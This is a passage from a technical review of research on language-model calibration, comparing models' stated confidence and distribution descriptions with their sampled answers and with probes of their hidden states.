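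The method needs few samples. On TriviaQA, this model's score improved from 84 with 10 samples to 82 with 40, and stayed there up to 100. With 10 samples, the method took 4.4 seconds of computing time per question, compared with 1.7 for a plain answer.

But this method doesn't show that a model has special access to its own distribution. The information comes from samples that anyone could read, and people who read the same kind of samples wrote summaries that scored about as well.

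Kirchhof and colleagues tried to make sampling unnecessary by training Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries that the sampling method had produced. After 20 passes through summaries for Natural Questions, the score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87. On new questions from the same set it improved only from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98. The researchers conclude that the model had memorised particular summaries instead of learning a general way to describe its answers.

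A shorter run of five passes improved the score on new Natural Questions by 2 points but worsened it on TriviaQA by 1. Five passes of training on TriviaQA summaries produced the same changes on both sets. Since the result depended on the test questions and not on the training set, the model may just have learned to hedge more, which helps when answers vary more often. Training the model to prefer such summaries to plain answers mostly made the scores worse. Other kinds of training may still succeed.

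### Newer models and other ways to ask

All the models in these experiments are open and date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Research on newer models mostly concerns a simpler ability, faithful calibration. It can be scored as one minus the average gap between how sure an assertion sounds and how consistently the model repeats it, with equal weight for every level of consistency. Yona and colleagues report that the best models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, while a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5.

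Reasoning models have the same difficulty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisiveness of the models' language with their token probabilities, hidden states and agreement among samples. Reasoning did not reliably improve the match, and prompts designed for models without reasoning didn't help either.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence, whereas the entropy of many sampled answers, grouped by meaning, was reliable. When they forced the model to reason at length before answering, its stated confidence became much more useful, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore its own answer distribution, somewhat as repeated sampling does. But the improvement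 is in a single number, and a model could get that number right while listing alternatives it would never give.

A more structured method is to ask for several answers with a probability for each. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses a prompt that requires fewer than five proposed answers, plus "None of the above", with confidences that sum to 1. The last option lets the model assign probability to answers it hasn't listed. This method generally gave better confidence estimates than other ways of asking, though it had limitations on some tasks.

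Training can improve such lists. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. The reward also depends on the alternatives' probabilities, so if a model is 60% sure of its top answer, it would be rewarded for distinguishing one alternative at 40% from two listed alternatives at 4% each.

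On a medical task in which several diagnoses could be correct, the model trained to give several answers gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per response, compared with 0.41 before training. A version trained to give one answer with a confidence found 0.65 in three separate attempts and used 1,378 tokens, compared with 510 for the model giving several answers. However, the single-answer version's first answer was correct more often (55% compared with 43%). On programming tasks, the model trained to give several answers was better on both measures.

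These scores compare the lists with correct answers, whereas SelfReflect compares them with the model's own samples. The two standards can conflict. If a model answers "Toulouse" in 40% of samples but has learned in training that such answers are almost always wrong, the reward favours a stated confidence near zero, while a faithful description of its samples would still report 40%.

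## Where models describe a distribution better than they sample from it

Scoring a description against a model's samples assumes that the samples better reflect what the model represents. In some of the vision experiments, behaviour revealed more than reports did. But language models can often describe a distribution accurately even when their repeated answers to one prompt show little more than its most probable value.

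### One draw at a time

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from five simple distributions: equal chances for the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. Each prompt stated the target distribution and asked for one draw. The team made 200 calls per target and measured the total-variation distance between the replies and the target. The average distance was 0.52, close to the 0.54 that a model would score by always giving the most probable answer.

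The distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52 with seven other prompts, which told the model about its bias, showed it examples or had it reason first. When the model described the target in a single call, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities, the distance was 0.03. The researchers scored the probabilities by having a computer draw 200 samples from them, which would produce a distance of about 0.03 by chance even if the probabilities were exact.

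The program that picks each token supplies the randomness, so for the 70/30 target the network only has to give A a probability of 0.7. But GPT-4o's scores for A and B differed by 14.75 nats, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Turning those odds into 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting OpenAI allows is 2. The model did use the figures in the prompt, since it answered B every time when the researchers swapped them to give B 70%.

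With one of the prompts, the model had to choose a random number between 0 and 1 itself, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Every number it chose for this 70% target was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A even though it followed the procedure correctly.

The lists of 20 were not random draws either. For each target, the items came in nearly the same order in every list, and for the fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It seems to have written out the right number of each outcome, which makes the list another description of the distribution. Lists with only one item did as badly as single draws.

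Jang and colleagues found the same gap in five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Single draws missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target, while lists never missed by more than 0.05. The severity varied a lot between models. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, whereas GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers.

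### Copying the prompt

Since the prompts stated the targets, describing them accurately may require little more than copying. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) give some reason to suspect this in *Sample What You Say*. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on standard families of distributions. For five of six families, the model could name the distribution and its parameters from a description of the process. But when it had to list outcomes with their probabilities, which it could not copy from the prompt, its lists missed the target by a median of 0.71. The prompt asked for only five outcomes, which may have added to the error for distributions with many outcomes.

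Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed the listing method, called Verbalized Sampling, in 2025 to get more varied output. A model lists several candidate answers with probabilities, and a program can then draw from the list. According to Arabi and colleagues, the original tests mostly measured variety, or used distributions a model had already learned, such as how often things occur in its training text. Those tests used much larger models and found that the benefit grew with size, so the failure of a 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about larger models.

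Survey questions are a stronger test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with five ordered options. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 simulated respondents, whom the prompts described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from the real distribution by 0.46. The difference was 0.22 when the model was asked once for the distribution of the population's answers, and 0.23 with Verbalized Sampling.

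The team also repeated 100 combinations of simulated person and question 50 times each. In 57 of them, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, and answers differed too little from person to person to make up for this. Matching the simulated people to each question's actual respondents did not help: the error was then 0.48.

GPT-4o's descriptions were also more accurate than its simulated answers where its information was poor. On the 25 questions it described worst, the descriptions were off by 0.34 and the simulated answers by 0.49.

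Besides describing versus sampling, these two methods differ in their subject, since one prompt is about a population and the other is about an individual. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already made a closer comparison, in which both methods had to represent the same group, such as Democrats. The questions covered American opinion, international opinion and interest in books. The table gives average total-variation distances from the human answers for three of the models.

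| Model | Description | 30 answers in one response | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36. The descriptions did better than that, and the unadjusted token probabilities did worse. The gap between a description and a list of 30 answers is weaker evidence, because a sample that small would miss by 0.12 even if it were drawn perfectly at random.

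The last column shows that rescaling GPT-4's token probabilities halved the error, which complicates the claim that changing the temperature can't help. Raising the temperature to 1.5 hardly helped GPT-4o in Jang and colleagues' survey test, but a researcher who has the token probabilities can rescale them by any amount. GPT-4's error after rescaling was also well below 0.36, so the rescaling did more than flatten the probabilities. GPT-4's small probabilities for the less likely options must have contained information about how people answer, even though the model would almost never have chosen those options.

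### How good the descriptions are

A description can also score well because it is vague. In *Speak vs. Know*, three open models described how people in 66 countries and regions answer the World Values Survey. The descriptions were flatter than the real distributions, with about a tenth more entropy, while the token probabilities had only a fifth to two thirds as much entropy as the real distributions. When OLMo-3.1-32B was not told whose opinions to describe, its descriptions matched Mongolia's answers better than those of almost any other country, although it was trained on hardly any Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a flat description fits them well.

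The descriptions were not clearly better at identifying a group's most common answer. Their top answer was about as close to the human one as the top answer from the token probabilities was, but the two top answers differed on 37% of questions. A model may therefore give one option the most weight when it describes the distribution of a group's opinions but choose another when it answers as a member of that group, so its answers are not just a narrower version of its description.

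*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to economic games and a personality survey, with nine tasks in all. Each model simulated a population by responding many times as individual people, and described it by giving the whole distribution in one response. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they described the population.

The size and direction of the gap depended on the task. In single-round games, the prompt contained only the rules, so any variety had to come from sampling. All 13 general-purpose models in the comparison did better on these games by describing. Claude Opus 5's average distance from the human choices, on a 100-point scale, was 26.7 when simulating and 8.9 when describing. But 11 of the 13 did better by simulating when they predicted people's ages from their personality scores. Each prompt then contained a different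 person's scores, which may have supplied the variety that sampling lacked. This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts also varied in several tasks where describing did better.

Training can also reverse the gap. Centaur-70B, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, was one of the best at simulating populations but the worst at describing them. On average, the standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of that of the human answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined the same way.

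### What post-training changes

Centaur's results suggest that most models give a narrow range of answers because of how developers train them. Jang and colleagues tested this by comparing base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions post-trained to follow instructions. They used five targets similar to those for GPT-4o, again with one draw per call.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
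|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored exactly what it would have scored by always giving one of the most probable answers. The base models were not reliable samplers either, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. The instruction-tuned Llama model was an exception, since it came closer to the 70/30 target than its base version did.

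OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage of training, and the error rose with each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show how much effect any stage would have on its own. Other kinds of extra training don't have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code, but none on instructions, had an error of 0.17.

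The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts, which might have helped them. To rule this out, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from post-training to a base model a quarter at a time. Qwen2.5's error rose from 0.20 with no change to 0.46 with the full change, and to 0.52 with 125% of the change.

Llama's base model could already describe distributions before post-training. When it listed 20 draws in one response, its average error was 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the instruction-tuned version. Post-training widened the gap between describing and sampling mainly by making sampling worse.

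Jang and colleagues suggest that post-training is a likely reason models describe a distribution better than they sample from it. Post-training usually scores one response at a time, so a model scores higher by always giving its best answer than by giving its second-best answer 30% of the time. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect of post-training on larger models is less certain.

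### Training models to sample what they state

If rewards for single answers cause the problem, rewards that depend on a group of answers might fix it. Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way. For each prompt, the model gave 64 answers, and answer i earned the reward

Aᵢ = 2(q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)),

where q(xᵢ) is the target probability of that answer and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of the other 63 answers that were the same. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model answers A 60 times and B four times. Each A then earns −0.47 and each B earns 0.50. The training method subtracts the group's average reward and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so B becomes more common.

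If all 64 answers were A, they would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. The method therefore needs some variety in the model's initial answers, and a model as certain of its answer as GPT-4o was when given the 70/30 target would almost never provide it.

The researchers subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. By this measure, the median error fell from 0.48 to 0.10 on most of the training distributions, and from 0.59 to 0.38 on five families of distributions outside the training set. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed.

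In a separate experiment, they trained the model on prompts that stated the colours in an urn or the distribution of a country's opinions. This removed 61% to 72% of the error on a new task about book preferences, though the model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points. It also removed 56% to 69% of the error when the test prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country. Some of this gain may come from the model spreading its answers more evenly in general.

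Despite the paper's title, the training target is the distribution in the prompt, which the model doesn't have to state. The results show that training can bring samples closer to a given distribution, but not that a model's samples would then match its description of its own likely answers.

### Samples as a standard for self-reports

If post-training has made a model's repeated answers less varied, a description that mentions alternatives may score badly on SelfReflect or faithful calibration even though the model represents those alternatives.

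How much samples agree also depends on the wording of the prompt. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details across their 100 calls per survey question. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. For Qwen3-8B, it reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own description from 0.51 to 0.29. The pooled answers were further from an even spread (0.36), so the rewording did more than add noise. On open-ended survey questions, paraphrasing the prompt raised the entropy of four models' answers by an average of 1.4 bits, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Fifty identical answers to one prompt are therefore weak evidence that a model represents no alternative.

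Samples can also be too spread out. Before Arabi and colleagues trained their model, it gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin that the prompt said would land heads 0.5% of the time. For some families of distributions, its draws were much more spread out than the target.

If a self-report is meant to describe what a model would answer when given the same prompt again, the model's samples are the right standard, however narrow they are. They are a poorer standard if the report is meant to describe what the model represents about the world. Nearly all the evidence that models describe distributions better than they sample from them concerns distributions stated in a prompt or the behaviour of other people. A model that describes American opinion better than it simulates it might still describe its own doubt about a date or a name badly, and the survey experiments did not test that.

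## How a stated confidence is computed inside the network

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its samples can reveal a gap, but not where the stated number comes from. In an open model, researchers can read the hidden states, change them and see whether the report changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They all work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.

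The experiments used trivia questions and the ten-class prompt described earlier, in which the model rates its own previous answer. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71).

### Computing confidence on request or in advance

The team compared two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the network computes its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that it computes something like confidence as it processes the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked.

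The order of the text makes it possible to test whether the network computes the information behind its rating before the request for one appears. A language model's hidden state at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. In the prompt, a newline follows the answer, then comes the request for a rating, and a final colon marks the point where the model must reply. The hidden state at the newline therefore can't depend on the request. If it still controls the rating, the network must have computed the relevant information beforehand.

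### Five ways of intervening

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the vector didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the newline raised the stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Steering at the next token had no effect.

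Patching tests whether a single position holds enough information to restore the stated confidence. The team replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none.

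In an ablation experiment, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the newline's hidden state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the newline contributes to them, but other positions or layers can partly make up for its loss.

The newline might hold only a copy of the answer, so the team also swapped the newline's hidden state between questions. Inserting the state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both changes were larger than the changes from swaps between answers with similar confidence.

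Finally, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the team blocked attention, the operation that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Blocking the final colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21%, and blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%.

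The table gives the layers where each intervention had its largest effect.

| Intervention | At the newline | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | after 30 |
| Ablation | 25 | after 30 |
| Blocking attention | 22–28 (newline to answer) | 30–36 (colon to newline) |

Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline, and several layers later to the point of report. This is evidence for cached retrieval, but the newline isn't the only route. With the longer prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could draw on the answer. When only the newline could draw on it, 40% still changed, so many ratings depended on other paths. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism, not the only one.

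The prompt also began with a statement that the model would see a question and its own earlier answer. That statement could itself have led the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments show that Gemma computes confidence before anyone asks for a rating, but they are weaker evidence that it does so whenever it answers a question.

The newline played the same special role with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model, patching and swapping worked, but ablating the newline had no effect. Information about confidence had accumulated over the written reasoning and was about as easy to decode from the last token of that reasoning as from the newline, so the model could probably retrieve it from the reasoning when processing the final colon.

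### What the stored signal contains

Stated confidence seems to reflect more than token probabilities. The researchers summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

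The team also tried steering, patching and ablation at the colon just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these interventions affected the rating.

These findings count against a simple version of the summary hypothesis, in which the stated confidence condenses only the token probabilities, but they don't rule out every link between the confidence and those probabilities. When an answer has several tokens, the network computes the probabilities of the later ones at the answer's own positions, and the newline draws on those same positions. Steering at the last answer token did change the stated confidence.

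The six measures also cover only the tokens the model chose. None of them gives the probability of a different answer, so stated confidence might still reflect how probability is spread across possible answers. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other, so some of the variation that token probabilities fail to predict may depend on the prompt.

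### First-order and second-order accounts

Researchers who study human decisions have a similar dispute about where confidence comes from. In first-order accounts, it comes from the same evidence as the decision, while in second-order accounts it comes from a separate but related evaluation of the decision. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe both with one model. The variable X_act determines the choice, and X_conf informs the confidence. Both are noisy signals of the truth, and a parameter ρ sets how strongly their noise is correlated. If ρ is 1 and both signals are equally noisy, they are identical and the model is first-order.

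Suppose someone judges whether dots are moving left or right and is correct 84% of the time. To rate confidence, the person also has a second signal, equally noisy but independent of the first. If the second signal is neutral, confidence should be 84%, because the choice is evidence about the direction. If it favours the opposite direction by 7.4 to 1, confidence should fall to 42%, meaning the choice was probably wrong. With only one signal, confidence in a choice between two options can't fall below 50%, because the person would have chosen the other option.

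Fleming and Daw's model predicts that confidence ratings separate right from wrong choices better when they are given after the choice than before it. An experiment with anagrams found this in people. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar, mostly modest improvement in language models, with the largest gains on mathematics. But a language model that has written out a solution also has more text to evaluate, so the improvement alone is weak evidence for a second-order process.

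A more direct test is whether a model can detect its own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities and stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74). Among the wrong answers, however, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48).

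The researchers argue that a purely first-order system can't conclude that it has made an error, because the answer it chose is always the most probable one. This argument works when there are two options but not for open questions, where the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30% and a first-order system could reject it for that reason. But such a system would tend to reject the answers with the lowest token probabilities, and Gemma did not do this among its wrong answers.

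A probe of the hidden state at the newline predicted the model's verdicts on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence a "partial, lossy readout" of a richer signal. But they trained the probe on the model's verdicts, so its success shows that the hidden state contains more information about the model's next judgement than stated confidence does, but not necessarily more about the truth.

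*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. A model's separate evaluation of its answer is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the evidence that produced the answer.

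### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

One hidden state can encode several quantities along different directions. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for directions that predict accuracy and stated confidence in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts at each problem. To measure confidence, they told the model not to solve the problem and asked how sure it was that it could. Linear probes of hidden states at the end of the prompt explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test problems.

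The two probes used nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Near-orthogonality is limited evidence that the probes pick up different information. In thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually close to right angles, and probes with very different weights can still make similar predictions if the entries of the hidden state are correlated.

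Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then removed one set at a time. Without the accuracy directions, a probe could still explain 96% to 99% as much of the variance in stated confidence as before. Without the confidence directions, a probe could explain 72% to 96% as much of the variance in accuracy as before, depending on the layer. The model seems to encode the two quantities mostly separately, with some overlap.

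The researchers conclude that models are badly calibrated because they fail to use information they already have. To put that information to use, the researchers used the accuracy probe's output to set how far to steer the stated confidence on each question. On mathematics problems, this cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.36 to 0.11. The information comes from the model's hidden states, but the researchers had to train the probe on graded answers to extract it. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe trained on the model's first answers changed with the answer the model kept after the user replied. Probes trained to predict accuracy may therefore partly measure commitment to an answer.

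The similarity between the two directions also depends on the prompt and on how researchers compute them. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions by subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high values. The similarity between these directions rose to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

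Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. However, they asked for the rating first in their combined prompt, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The instruction to solve the problem may have caused it.

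The model in Miao and Ungar's study also made a different judgement from Gemma's. It had to state its confidence before answering, so it was judging its ability to solve the problem, whereas Gemma rated a particular answer.

### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Language models state high confidence in many wrong answers, which should not happen if they evaluate each answer in a sophisticated way. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for this overconfidence. They had two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. Just before each rating, the researchers measured how strongly the network favoured high numbers over low ones.

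The researchers selected wrong answers that the model rated highly, but only where it rated the right answer much lower. They then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to the difference between the two ratings. In each model, the 3,000 most important connections made up less than 0.6% of the total, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

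To find out what these components respond to, the team replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of alternative. In one example, the question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation, and Qwen had answered "architect". The last column shows the average change in the preference for high numbers, which was about 10 with the model's own answers.

| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
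| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The right answer lowered confidence about as much as an absurd one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever the model has said, largely regardless of whether it is true. They also found that these components overlap little with the ones that retrieve facts, with only about three of the top ten in common.

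The selection of cases limits this conclusion. If a network wrongly encodes Feilden as an architect, a competent evaluation based on that information would also reject "politician", "priest" and "board game". The researchers chose cases in which the right answer lowered confidence, which favoured questions on which the network had wrong information. When they analysed cases in which the right answer raised confidence, they found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The results identify one source of overconfidence, but they don't show that stated confidence generally ignores whether an answer is right.

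Weakening the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But its Brier score was worse there (0.161) than under a weaker intervention (0.146), which gave a calibration error of 0.063. Since the answers were the same, the stronger intervention must have reduced resolution.

### Comparison with the three architectures from vision

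In vision, Hansmann-Roth and colleagues considered a shared representation, a derived summary and independent representations. For language models, a representation shared by the answer and the report fits poorly if it means the token distribution, because token probabilities explain little of the stated confidence. Full independence also fits poorly, because the hidden state at the newline depends on information from the answer and stated confidence is somewhat related to token probabilities.

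In Fleming and Daw's model, these possibilities are points on a scale. Confidence looks like a degraded readout of the evidence when the signal behind it is noisier than the signal behind the choice but closely correlated with it, and like the product of a parallel process when the correlation is weak. In Gemma, the six measures of token probability had a combined correlation of only 0.32 with stated confidence, which is closer to the parallel end. This figure isn't directly comparable with the near-zero correlations in the vision study, because that study compared uncertainty across people, not across questions.

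The derived summary is the closest match for Gemma, except that the report seems to summarise an evaluation the network makes after processing the answer, instead of the distribution that produced the answer. The hidden state holding this evaluation contains more than the rating conveys, but that doesn't show that it represents a distribution. The probes and interventions tested how the state relates to ratings, verdicts and correctness. To match the account from vision, the hidden state after "Paris" would also have to encode how probable "Toulouse" was, which none of these experiments tested.

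## What probes of hidden states recover about a model's predictions

A hidden state could contain more information about a model's possible answers than a confidence rating conveys. Several teams have tested this by training probes to predict, before a model answers, how its answers will be distributed. The probes recover the distribution's centre and spread fairly well, but there is little evidence yet that they recover its shape.

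### What a probe's score shows

If a probe does well on new questions, the hidden state contains information about the probe's target, such as the median of 100 sampled answers. A poor score may mean that the information is missing or that the probe has the wrong form. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted whether the majority answer from five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would be right when the model reasoned at length. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76, so the hidden state contained information that the linear probe missed.

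When every possible answer is a single token, the last layer's hidden state determines the complete answer distribution, because the network computes its next-token probabilities directly from that state. This reasoning doesn't extend to longer answers, because the model computes the probabilities of later tokens only after it has generated the earlier ones.

### Predicting a number before its first digit

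Numbers with several digits make a good test. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, writes numbers one digit at a time. After "1" it could go on to 1.5 or 1,500, and the size of the number stays open until the model writes a decimal point or stops. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether the hidden states already reveal the number before the first digit. Their method has four steps:

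1. Write a series of 3 to 40 numbers as text, ending with a comma. The series came from sine waves, other simple functions and random noise.
2. Record the hidden state at the last token in each of the last eight layers, and join the eight vectors into one with 32,768 entries.
3. Have the model continue the series 100 times, to get 100 samples of the next number.
4. Train a probe to predict a property of those samples from the joined vector.

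The targets ranged from thousandths to thousands, and with an ordinary squared error the largest numbers would dominate training, so the researchers split the prediction in two. One part of the probe assigns probabilities to the possible orders of magnitude, and the other predicts the value on the corresponding scale. For 347, the order of magnitude is 2 and the scaled value is 3.47. On series between −1 and 1, this design cut the squared error by 33% to 42% compared with an ordinary neural network.

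The probe identified the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. On series between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median of the samples. Using the average of the input series as the prediction gave an error of at least 0.035. The probe's error was higher (0.015) for the number the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this number is a by-product of writing digit by digit and doesn't directly reflect the distribution.

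The probe was also about as accurate as the model at forecasting the true next number. Its error matched the error from averaging 20 to 25 of the model's samples. The probe took 0.034 seconds, including computing the hidden states, while generating a single sample took 1.59 seconds.

### Seven quantiles and the pinball loss

To measure spread, Piskorz and colleagues trained a second probe to predict seven quantiles: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so the 50% quantile is the median.

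Quantiles are elicitable, and the rule that elicits them is the pinball loss. If the probe predicts q for the quantile at level τ and a sample turns out to be y, the loss is

max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)).

Suppose the probe predicts 10 for the 95% quantile. The loss is then 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 for a sample of 14 and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for a sample of 6. Because a sample above the prediction adds 19 times as much loss as one equally far below it, the average loss is lowest when 19 samples fall below the prediction for every one above. For the 50% quantile, both losses would be 2, and the best prediction is the median.

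The interval between the predicted 25% and 75% quantiles should contain half of the model's samples, and it contained 48.2% to 52.7% of them across four sets of series on different scales. The 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the samples, and the 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%.

These are averages over many series, so intervals that are too wide for some series can offset intervals that are too narrow for others. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, is a better test of whether the probe distinguishes certain from uncertain predictions. The predicted and sampled ranges agreed closely after the researchers divided each by its median. Part of that agreement comes from the division, because the two medians are nearly equal and both ratios become large when the medians are close to zero.

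The outer quantiles were much less accurate than the median. The table gives the average absolute error for series between −1 and 1.

| Quantile | 2.5% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Some of the error in the tails comes from noise in the target, since only two or three of 100 samples lie beyond the 2.5% quantile. Still, an average error of about 0.6 is large for such series, even though the 95% intervals had almost the right coverage.

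The method also worked with four other models, including Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, though each model needs its own probe. A probe worked less well on data from sources it had not trained on. The researchers collected about 45,000 real series from 31 sources, such as airline passenger numbers. When the probe had trained on series from all the sources, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. This fell to 82.1% on sources new to the probe, and to 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series.

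### Spread without a tested shape

Seven quantiles outline a distribution only coarsely, but they could in principle reveal its shape. In a Gaussian, the 90% interval is 2.4 times as wide as the interquartile range. In a uniform distribution it is 1.8 times as wide, and with two narrow, equally likely peaks the two are almost equally wide. In a skewed distribution, corresponding quantiles above and below the median would lie at unequal distances from it.

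Piskorz and colleagues chose quantiles because the model's distributions might be skewed or have several peaks, but they didn't test whether the probe recovered either feature. The coverage results don't show whether it did, because a probe that predicted only a median and a width for each series, and assumed the same average shape for all of them, could also get the right coverage at all three levels. In their abstract, they describe what the hidden states reveal as "summary statistics".

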